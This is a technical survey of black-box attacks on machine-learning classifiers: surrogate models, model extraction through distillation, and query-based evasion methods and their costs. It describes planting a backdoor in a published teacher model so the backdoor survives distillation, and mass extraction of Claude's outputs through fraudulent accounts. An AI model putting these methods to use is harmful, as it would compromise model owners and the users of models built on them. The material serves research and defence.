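# Attacks on black-box models with and without surrogate models: methods, costs and evidence

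## What black-box attacks are and how their cost is counted

A black-box attack on a machine-learning model is an attack by someone who cannot see the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Most commercial models are black boxes to their customers, who send in an input and get back only an answer. An attacker in that position has broadly two options. One is to train a second model that imitates the victim (the model under attack; the word also covers its developer), work out an attack on the imitation, and count on that attack also working on the original. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate, substitute, shadow or proxy model. The other option is to search for a working attack on the victim itself by trial and error. The choice depends largely on how much work each option takes. A surrogate takes a lot of work to set up but little to reuse, while trial and error needs no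 setup but starts again with every input.

The same choice comes up when the target is a model that someone else will later build from one the attacker has tampered with.

### Adversarial examples and the missing gradient

A classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of $N$ classes, for example a photograph to "stop sign" or "yield sign". A neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the model's scores, and the class with the highest score is its label. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that labels carry less information about the model than scores do, but are more often available to a real attacker.

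Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search for one as training in reverse. The parameters stay fixed and the attacker changes the input to raise the loss:

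$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows. For images, $S$ is often the set of changes that move no pixel by more than some small $\varepsilon$. Other papers look for the smallest change that flips the label. Success is reported as the share of inputs that fool the model at a fixed $\varepsilon$ in the first version, and as the size of the change after a fixed amount of effort in the second.

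An attacker who has the parameters can solve this with the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss would rise with a small change to each pixel. Back-propagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and projects the image back into $S$ after each one.

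Projected gradient descent (PGD) works well. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no method using only gradients will find inputs with much higher loss. The evidence covers two small datasets and cannot exclude a rare input with much higher loss that PGD misses, but the white-box problem is tractable for practical purposes.

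Losing access to the gradient weakens attackers but doesn't stop them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives a rough idea of the difference. Its CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest gradient-based attacks and more than 64% against black-box attacks that carried over from other models.

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient by back-propagation, which needs the model's architecture and parameters. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) describes a crude replacement that works if the victim returns scores. The attacker sends the victim the input with one coordinate raised by $h$, sends it again with that coordinate lowered by $h$, and divides the difference in the scores by $2h$. Each input sent and the answer returned count as one query,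 so this takes two queries per coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and ten PGD steps require more than 61,000. If the victim returns only labels, this method fails at most points, because a tiny change to the input leaves the label unchanged and the difference is zero. The attacker first has to find the boundary between two classes and probe there.

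The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by this kind of knowledge, from white-box through a range of gray-box cases to black-box. For counting costs, it helps to split the black-box end further:

| Access | What the attacker sees | Where a gradient can come from |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and parameters, often the training data | The model itself, exactly |
| Score | Class probabilities for each query, sometimes only the top few | Differences between scores, or a surrogate |
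| Label | The final label for each query | Probing near a class boundary, or a surrogate |
| No queries | No answers from the victim at all | Only a surrogate that the attacker trained on other data |

Attacks that work directly with scores are called score-based, and those that work directly with labels are called decision-based. For the last row, NIST lists several papers in which the attacker trains a group of models without querying the target and relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another.

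### Distillation, and why a surrogate is a student

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Companies use it to make models that can run on a phone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. The paper starts from the idea that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and that ratio reflects how the model generalises.

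The trouble is that such probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Take three classes with logits 10, 5 and 0. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At $\tau = 5$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the order of the wrong answers is now plain to see. The student trains on these softened targets together with the true labels. In the notation of Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, the loss is

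$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z_S, y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_T^{\tau} \,\|\, p_S^{\tau}\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy of the student's ordinary output with the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is $\sum_i p_{T,i}^{\tau} \log (p_{T,i}^{\tau}/p_{S,i}^{\tau})$, which is zero only when the student's and teacher's probabilities match for every class. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true labels. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises. The gradient of the softened term with respect to a student logit is $(p_{S,i}^{\tau} - p_{T,i}^{\tau})/\tau$, and at high temperature the gap between the two probabilities also shrinks roughly as $1/\tau$, so the gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\tau^2$.

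On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained normally made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

Suppose an attacker sends chosen inputs to a victim model, records the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. This is the same problem as distillation with the victim as teacher, which *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) writes as minimising the average discrepancy between student and teacher over a dataset. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) uses "teacher" and "victim" as two names for the same target. Model extraction is the general term for copying a model through its answers. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) calls distillation a special case of it, in which the person training the student also has the teacher's internals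 and training data. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), however, a distillation method suits an attacker only if the student needs nothing but the teacher's outputs and the teacher has finished training before the student starts.

Extraction is the same operation as distillation even when the victim returns only labels, though each answer then contains less information. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) distinguishes the two because extraction normally sees only labels, whereas distillation always has the full probabilities, and this is true of many victims. But if $\tau = 1$ and the teacher's distribution puts all its weight on the one label $\hat{y}$ that the victim returned, the KL term reduces to $-\log p_S(\hat{y})$, which is ordinary cross-entropy with the victim's answer in place of the true label. An attacker without true labels also drops the CE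 term by setting $\alpha = 1$.

If the victim returns all its probabilities, the attacker can carry out the complete distillation procedure. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, so the attacker can soften the probabilities at any temperature, as far as rounding allows. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) bases an extraction attack on the distillation loss in this way.

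An attacker's purpose differs from a phone maker's. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* distinguishes between copies that perform as well as the victim (accuracy) and copies that behave like it (fidelity). A surrogate for making adversarial examples needs fidelity, which includes reproducing the victim's mistakes. Papernot and colleagues say they chose their method's training inputs to reproduce the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, rather than to get the highest accuracy.

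### A deployed victim and a future student

Most of the literature concerns attackers who can query a deployed model and want it to misclassify particular inputs. Papernot and colleagues attacked a model hosted by the company MetaMind this way, seeing only the labels it returned. The model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they had made using their surrogate.

With a future student, the roles are reversed, so the attacker supplies the teacher and the victim trains the student. In Wang and Zhao's scenario, the attacker plants a backdoor in a teacher, which is a hidden behaviour activated by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger. The attacker then uploads the teacher to a public repository. An unsuspecting developer downloads it, distils a small student from it and deploys the student. The attacker has every parameter of the teacher but does not know the student's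 architecture, the distillation method, the temperature or the developer's data. The attacker also cannot query the student, because it does not exist yet when the teacher is being prepared. Wang and Zhao do, however, assume that the attacker's data come from a similar distribution to the developer's.

A backdoor would not obviously survive distillation, because the developer's data contain no trigger. But a student can sometimes learn to recognise things missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data used to distil an MNIST student, and after they corrected a single bias value, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities for the other digits contained the information it needed. The teacher's outputs may not contain such information about a backdoor, however. Wang and Zhao cite experiments in which ordinary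 backdoors transferred weakly, and they suppose that the teacher's outputs on clean inputs carried almost no trace of the hidden behaviour. This is why simulated distillation is useful to an attacker, who distils a surrogate student, checks whether the backdoor transferred, and adjusts the teacher accordingly.

### Two meanings of "surrogate-free"

Two research groups use the term "surrogate-free" for attacks that have little in common. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) apply it strictly, to a decision-based attack on a deployed victim. The attack uses no substitute model, does not reconstruct scores from labels and does not estimate the gradient. The paper starts from an older criticism of surrogates, that training one takes many queries before the attacker has a single adversarial example. It extends this criticism to gradient estimation, because the adversarial example does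 not improve during those queries either.

Wang and Zhao use "surrogate-free" to mean that the attacker trains no surrogate student and runs no simulated distillation. Their BackWeak attack uses exact gradients throughout, because the attacker owns the teacher, and by the standard of Maho and colleagues one could fairly call the teacher a stand-in for the student. Maho and colleagues would not call a score-based attack surrogate-free if it estimates gradients, even if it has no surrogate model. SurFree reduces the number of queries, while BackWeak reduces computing time.

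### What an attacker pays for

The costs fall into six items, and the approaches distribute them quite differently.

| Cost item | Surrogate for a deployed victim | Direct attack on a deployed victim | Simulated distillation for a future student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off queries | Answers for the surrogate's training set | None | None |
| One-off training time | Training the surrogate | None | Training the teacher and surrogate students |
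| Queries per attacked input | One, to submit the finished example | Hundreds to a million | One, to submit the input with its trigger |
| Computing time per input | Gradient steps on the surrogate | The search itself, plus waiting for answers | Almost none |
| Data | Inputs of roughly the right kind | The input to attack | A labelled dataset like the developer's |
| Risk of detection | Unusual traffic before the attack | Many near-identical queries during it | Someone inspects the published teacher |

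Queries made once, rather than for each input, can be few. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on models hosted by Amazon and Google after 800 queries to the victim. The number of queries per input has varied far more. Maho and colleagues report around a million queries per image for an early decision-based attack, and tens of thousands and then thousands for later ones. They also cite a running time of 20 minutes per image for an early score-based attack. Simulated distillation needs no queries, but Wang and Zhao report that one such attack, SCAR, took 20.75 hours on a high-end graphics card for CIFAR-10.

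An attacker who uses the victim model to label data can begin with as few as ten images of each digit, even though the victims that Papernot and colleagues considered were trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples.

The risk of detection is the hardest item to quantify. Papernot and colleagues warn that making many queries makes an attacker easy to spot, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats as the modern form of the threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges. The companies allegedly wanted to improve their own models, so the case is evidence of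 how extraction traffic looks but offers little evidence about adversarial examples.

For the items one can count, the total for $n$ attacked inputs is

$$\text{total cost} = \text{one-off cost} + n \times \text{cost per input}$$

The sum has to stay in one unit, queries or hours, unless the attacker can convert both to money. A surrogate has a large one-off term and a small per-attack term, a direct attack has the reverse, and the $n$ at which their totals meet is the break-even point. Finding it requires figures for the same victim, the same bound on the change and the same attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that produce the intended error. The 800 queries above were for attacks on two cloud classifiers, and the million were for one image with a very small change, so their ratio would be meaningless. Failures count too. At a success rate of 84%, each success takes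 about a fifth more queries or hours than each attempt. For an attack on a future student, nearly all the work is in the one-off term, and the attacker does it before knowing whether anyone will download the teacher.

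## From evasion theory to trained substitutes, 2005 to 2017

A spammer trying to get past a filter needs only one version of a message that the filter lets through and that still sells the product. The spammer doesn't need to know how the filter treats other messages, unless learning this is the only way to find that version. Theorists studied whether evading a classifier requires learning it about a decade before Papernot and colleagues attacked a network on a commercial service. If it does, every black-box attacker has to build some kind of surrogate.

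### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

Earlier theory had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed only that the attacker can send queries. Their classifier labels every input as malicious or harmless. The attacker starts with one example of each, may submit any other input, and has an ideal message $x^A$ from which every departure has a price:

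$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|$$

The weight $a_i$ measures how much a one-unit change to feature $i$ hurts the attacker. Removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words. Adding up the weighted sizes of these changes gives a weighted $\ell_1$ distance.

The attacker succeeds by finding an input that the classifier passes and that has a cost at most $k$ times the lowest cost of any such input. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features, for example as its square or cube. The attacker doesn't need to model the whole classifier to meet this definition.

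Lowd and Meek's first algorithm builds a surrogate of a linear classifier, which flags an input when the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with the malicious example and changes its features one by one to match a harmless example until the label flips. The feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature finds the boundary, and a step of one unit away from the boundary gives a starting point at a known distance. The attacker then searches along every other feature for the point where the label flips. The further away that point is, the smaller the feature's weight, so these searches recover all the weights up to a common scale. The lowest-cost way to cross a linear boundary is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit of change, and a search along that feature completes the attack. The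 result has at most $1+r$ times the minimum cost, for any margin $r$ the attacker chooses.

Words in an email are either present or absent, so a spammer can't change a feature gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that with such yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Evading the filter is still easy if every change counts equally. The attacker starts from a harmless email and lists how it differs from the ideal spam, then repeatedly drops a difference, or swaps two differences for a new one, and keeps the result whenever it passes the filter. If the final message had more than twice as many differences as the passing message with the fewest, some difference in that message would help it pass the filter more than two of the final message's differences combined, and the algorithm would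 have found that swap. The search therefore ends with at most twice the minimum number of differences, without the attacker having learned the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested their attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the runs that got started came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against the first filter and 119,000 against the second, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16.3% of the runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second, the algorithm couldn't start because it never found a feature that mattered. Lowd and Meek say they designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

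### Evading a classifier without learning it

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers in which one of the two classes is a convex region, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag the rest. Learning the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries in the number of features $D$, but the paper showed that polynomially many are enough to find an evading input whose $\ell_1$ distance from the attacker's ideal input is close to the minimum. The attacker needs only one input that is near-optimal for every classifier consistent with the answers so far, so most of the boundary can stay unknown.

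The argument is simplest when the flagged class is the convex one. For a given budget $C$, the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around $x^A$ with $2D$ corners, two for each feature, each differing from $x^A$ in only that feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier flags all of them, it must also flag everything inside the diamond, since every point there is a weighted average of corners, and $C$ is too low to evade the classifier. If the classifier passes a corner, the attacker has a working input at cost $C$. Either result narrows the possible range of the minimum cost.

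The attacker repeats this as a binary search on $C$. Let $C^-$ be the cost of the cheapest working input known at the start, and $C^+$ a cost known to be too low. Each round tries the geometric mean of the two, and the number of rounds needed to come within a factor $1+r$ of the minimum is

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+r)} \right\rceil$$

The whole search takes at most $2D \cdot L$ queries. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels as features, a starting ratio of 1,024 and a margin of 10% give $L = 7$ and a total of at most 10,976 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least $D$ queries in the worst case, so no other method can do much better in that case.

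If the convex class is the one that passes, the diamond can touch it between the corners, so checking the corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues then sample randomly inside the region, which takes on the order of $D^5$ queries. This is polynomial in the number of features $D$, but for 784 features it comes to about $3 \times 10^{14}$ queries, too many to be practical.

Most of this fails for deep networks, starting with convexity. The midpoint between an image of a 7 shifted left and one shifted right shows two faint 7s side by side, and a network need not classify it as a 7. Without convexity, a classifier can flag every corner of a diamond and still pass some of the inputs inside it.

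The cost measure doesn't suit images either. A corner of the diamond changes a single pixel by the whole budget, but a pixel can't go beyond black or white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each unit of change costs 1, every corner lies outside the set of valid images as soon as $C$ exceeds 1. Attackers on images usually limit the largest change to any pixel, or the Euclidean length of the whole change. For both measures, Nelson and colleagues prove that getting close to the minimum can take exponentially many queries even when the flagged class is convex. For Euclidean length the worst case is at least

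$$\left(\frac{(1+r)^2}{(1+r)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

With 784 features, coming within a factor of two of the minimum could take $(4/3)^{391}$ queries, or roughly $10^{49}$.

This bound applies to guaranteeing a near-optimal result in the worst case. An attacker who will accept any sufficiently small change may need far fewer queries, but has no guarantee of success. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space. This assumption suits images better than spam, because any grid of valid pixel values is an image, while a spammer has to turn a list of features back into an email.

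### A surrogate trained on similar data

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online later, gave up the guarantee and attacked an approximate copy. Their attacker knows which features the victim uses and what type of classifier it is, but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker collects a separate sample of similar data, has the victim label it where possible, and trains a surrogate of the same type on the result. The surrogate computes a score $\hat{g}(x)$, which is negative for inputs it would pass. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker follows the gradient of this score downhill:

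$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the input. Lowd and Meek's attacker stops at the smallest change that passes. Biggio and colleagues use the full allowance $d_{\max}$ to push the score as far below zero as possible, because a defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch an input that barely passes. The extra margin should also help when $\hat{g}$ is only an estimate of the victim's score.

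The surrogate's estimate of the victim's score is least reliable where there are no training data. Gradient descent can lead into a region that contains neither malicious nor harmless files. Training has not fixed either model's score there, so an input that evades the surrogate may not evade the victim. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective, which they call mimicry, that rewards resemblance to known harmless samples. This keeps the search where the surrogate is more reliable, but the path is less direct and may need more changes.

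The attack's targets were detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them tends to corrupt the file. Each target learned from 500 files and each surrogate from 100. With full knowledge of a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary), the attacker almost always got a malicious file past the detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. With only the surrogate, the attacker did slightly worse. Neural networks were harder to evade with plain gradient descent, because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary and gave the search no slope to follow. Adding the mimicry term allowed the search to make progress.

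The conditions favored the surrogate, which used the same features and type of model as the victim, and data from the same collection. The victim's answers also added very little, because the victims classified almost every file correctly and Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels. The attack therefore needed at most 100 queries and could have worked without any. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, calls the loss from having to learn a surrogate predictable but still rates the attack as very effective under realistic conditions.

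The survey also covers an alternative that uses no surrogate. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters a malicious file and keeps the variants that do best against the victim. According to Papernot and colleagues, this attack needed the victim's scores and took six days to find 500 evading files. The survey describes it as unsuitable for attackers with limited time, computing power or queries.

### A surrogate trained on the victim's answers

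Collecting 100 PDF files is easy, but collecting enough labelled data for a deep network is not. Papernot and colleagues therefore generate most of the training inputs artificially and get all of the labels from the victim, whose architecture they don't know:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set $S_0$ of realistic inputs.
2. The attacker picks an architecture for the surrogate $F$ that suits the task. For images this would normally be a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns.
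3. The victim labels every input in the current set $S_\rho$ that it has not labelled before.
4. The attacker trains $F$ on the labelled set, starting from scratch.
5. The attacker makes one new input from every input in the set and adds the new ones to the old.
6. After several rounds of steps 3 to 5, the attacker makes adversarial examples on $F$, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the victim.

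Step 5, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, is the new part. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is a table of derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the surrogate's output for that class changes with that pixel. If $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the victim gave to $x$, the new set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\, x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\} \cup S_\rho$$

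The square brackets select the row for the victim's label, and the sign function reduces each entry to $+1$ or $-1$. Every pixel therefore moves by $\lambda$, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the surrogate's output for that label. Papernot and colleagues reason that the surrogate needs the most labels in directions where its output varies a lot. They first tried choosing inputs with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't look like the data.

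Each round doubles the set, and each input costs one query, so a seed of $n$ inputs takes $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. A seed of 100 grows to 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and finally 6,400 in six rounds. Ten rounds would take 102,400. To prevent this, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then augment only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs in each later round, which brings the total to

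$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds take 2,000 queries and ten rounds take 3,600. A second refinement reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. Without it, repeated steps push pixels outside the valid range, and the attacker has to clip them.

None of these queries produces an adversarial example, and this objection later led researchers to attack the victim model directly. The seed set also proved unnecessary, because later methods generate all of their training inputs.

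### The tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For the test on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the company's service trained a network on them in 36 hours. MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97% but nothing about the architecture or training method. They did the same with Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, whose models reached about 92%. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For Amazon and Google they tried two kinds of surrogate, a deep network and logistic regression (a simple linear model).

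| Victim | Seed set | Queries | Misclassified, neural surrogate | Misclassified, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 84.24% | not tried |
| MetaMind | 100 digits drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% | not tried |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 2,000 (both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
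| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 2,000 (both refinements) | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The figure of 9,600 queries comes from the formula, which doubles 150 six times. Those queries were used to attack 10,000 images, so the surrogate took less than one query per image, plus one to submit each finished example.

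The surrogates copied MetaMind's model poorly. The one whose training set was expanded from hand-drawn digits classified only 67.00% of test images correctly, yet almost four-fifths of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's model. This attack also doesn't require learning the victim's whole decision boundary, though here the evidence is only experimental.

Papernot and colleagues commissioned all three models from commercial services for the experiment, so the models were not products that anyone relied on. Each classified ten digits in grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. They got 5 to 8% of digits wrong, compared with about 1.5% for Hinton and colleagues' small network before distillation. Papernot and colleagues do not report subtracting these ordinary errors from the success rates.

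The permitted change was also large. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 lets each pixel shift by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit legible but is easy to see. In trials against the team's own network, 22.35% of adversarial examples transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The main reported success rates would probably have been much lower under a stricter limit.

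For a second, somewhat harder task, Papernot and colleagues trained a victim on 35,000 small colour images of 43 kinds of traffic sign and attacked it from seeds of 1,000 or 500 images. Between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. By the doubling formula, six rounds from 1,000 images take 64,000 queries, more than the number of images in the victim's training set. On this task, the attacker needs far fewer real images than the victim's training set contains, but saves hardly any labelling.

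The choice of architecture matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest. They compared nine surrogates for an MNIST victim, one with the victim's own architecture, and described the effect on transfer as limited. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the surrogate with the victim's architecture had the highest transfer rate, 75.74%, while the other eight ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. The three without convolutional layers had the lowest rates. With larger perturbations, the eight levelled off between 72% and 80%, so a well-chosen architecture mainly helps an attacker who has to keep perturbations small.

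A surrogate can be a better source of gradients than the victim. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a model more robust. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST victim this way with examples at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Attacks using the victim's gradients succeeded on 10.12% of images, and attacks using a surrogate's gradients succeeded on 38.54%. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which the defence flattens the victim's loss around the training images and leaves its gradients of little use there. The vulnerable directions still exist, and an attacker can find them with an undefended surrogate. They found the same pattern for defensive distillation, which trains the victim on the softened outputs of another network.

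The comparison somewhat overstates the surrogate's advantage, because the attack with the victim's own gradients took a single step, and several smaller steps might have done better. The advantage also disappeared when the defender trained on larger changes. After the defender trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the surrogate attack succeeded on only 1.31% of images at the same $\varepsilon$.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

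The attack depends on two separately trained models making the same mistake. Part of the reason is visible in the fast gradient sign method. Let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss at the same image. The attacker adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_S)$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the victim's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_{V,i}|\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the two gradients have the same sign at pixel $i$ and $-1$ if they don't. If the signs agree everywhere, the attack works as well as it would with the victim's own gradient. If they are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel. Partial agreement is worth something too: with equally important pixels and agreement on 60% of them, the loss rises by 20% of the white-box amount.

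Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs of the surrogate's and victim's gradients agree, using a chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of results depart from what would be expected if they were independent. Pairs of surrogate and victim scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and grew as the surrogate was trained. The gradients are certainly related, but the score is a poor predictor of transfer, since the surrogate with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score. Their pixel-by-pixel plots of the agreement fit the results better, because surrogates with lower transfer rates matched the victim's signs at fewer pixels.

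Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied what affects the likelihood of transfer, both for adversarial examples and for poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. They identified two main factors, the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, and confirmed them on a range of linear and non-linear classifiers.

The first factor also follows from the gradients. If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of the change to $\varepsilon$ and moves along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about $\varepsilon\,\|g_V\| \cos\theta$, where $g_V$ is the victim's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of $g_V$ depends only on the victim and the image, so a victim whose loss changes steeply is easier to fool with any surrogate whose gradient points in roughly the same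 direction as $g_V$.

The surrogate's complexity can matter only through the angle. A very flexible model trained on few labels may pick up quirks of its training set, which then skew the direction of its gradient. The results for Amazon and Google fit this explanation. With 800 queries, logistic regression beat the deep network on both services, but with 6,400 the deep network was slightly ahead on Amazon and clearly ahead on Google. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, though, which gave the simpler surrogate an advantage there.

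Gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of an image, and a change of 0.3 per pixel goes well beyond them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports measurements at a larger scale, starting with the number of independent directions in which adversarial examples transfer. Between two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, there were 25 such directions out of a possible 784. They are a small share of the space, but they give an attacker many ways to fool both models.

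The second measurement compares how far an image must move in a given direction to cross each model's decision boundary. The gap between the two crossings was on average smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. This was true in both adversarial and ordinary directions, and for models of different types. With boundaries this close together, an attacker who moves an image a little past the surrogate's boundary will often cross the victim's as well. The closeness of the boundaries also explains why larger changes transfer better.

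Despite these results, adversarial examples don't always transfer between models that are accurate on a task but not robust. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adversarial examples made to fool linear models did not transfer to quadratic ones on a modified version of MNIST. Transfer therefore depends on the data as well as the models, and high transfer rates on ordinary MNIST don't guarantee that a surrogate will work on another task.

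## Attacks that query the victim directly, 2017 to 2026

A direct attack starts again with every image, so most research on such attacks since 2017 has aimed to reduce the number of queries per image.

### The case against substitutes

Transfer from a surrogate fails on many inputs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight transfer attacks on eleven classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers labelled 89.4% of the images correctly before the attacks and between 17.7% and 58.4% afterwards, depending on the attack. Even the strongest attack left one classifier with 11.9% accuracy and another with 24.0%. These figures are averages over many surrogates, none of which was trained on the victim's outputs, so an attacker with a well-matched surrogate could expect to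 do better.

The other objection is that the queries spent on training produce no adversarial example. This matters most when the attacker has only a few inputs. Maho and colleagues add that access to a commercial model usually costs money and is limited.

### Estimating gradients from scores

ZOO, a score-based attack from 2017, takes its name from zeroth-order optimization, which means optimizing a function without access to its gradient. It uses finite differences, which take two queries for each pixel value. Some ImageNet classifiers take images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so a single full gradient requires

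$$2 \times (299 \times 299 \times 3) = 2 \times 268{,}203 = 536{,}406 \text{ queries}$$

Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take more than five million queries. ZOO avoids computing full gradients by estimating the derivatives for a few randomly chosen input values, changing only those, and then choosing others. It was still slow. According to Maho and colleagues, the first score-based attacks took hundreds of thousands of queries per ImageNet image, and the 20-minute running time they cite is for ZOO.

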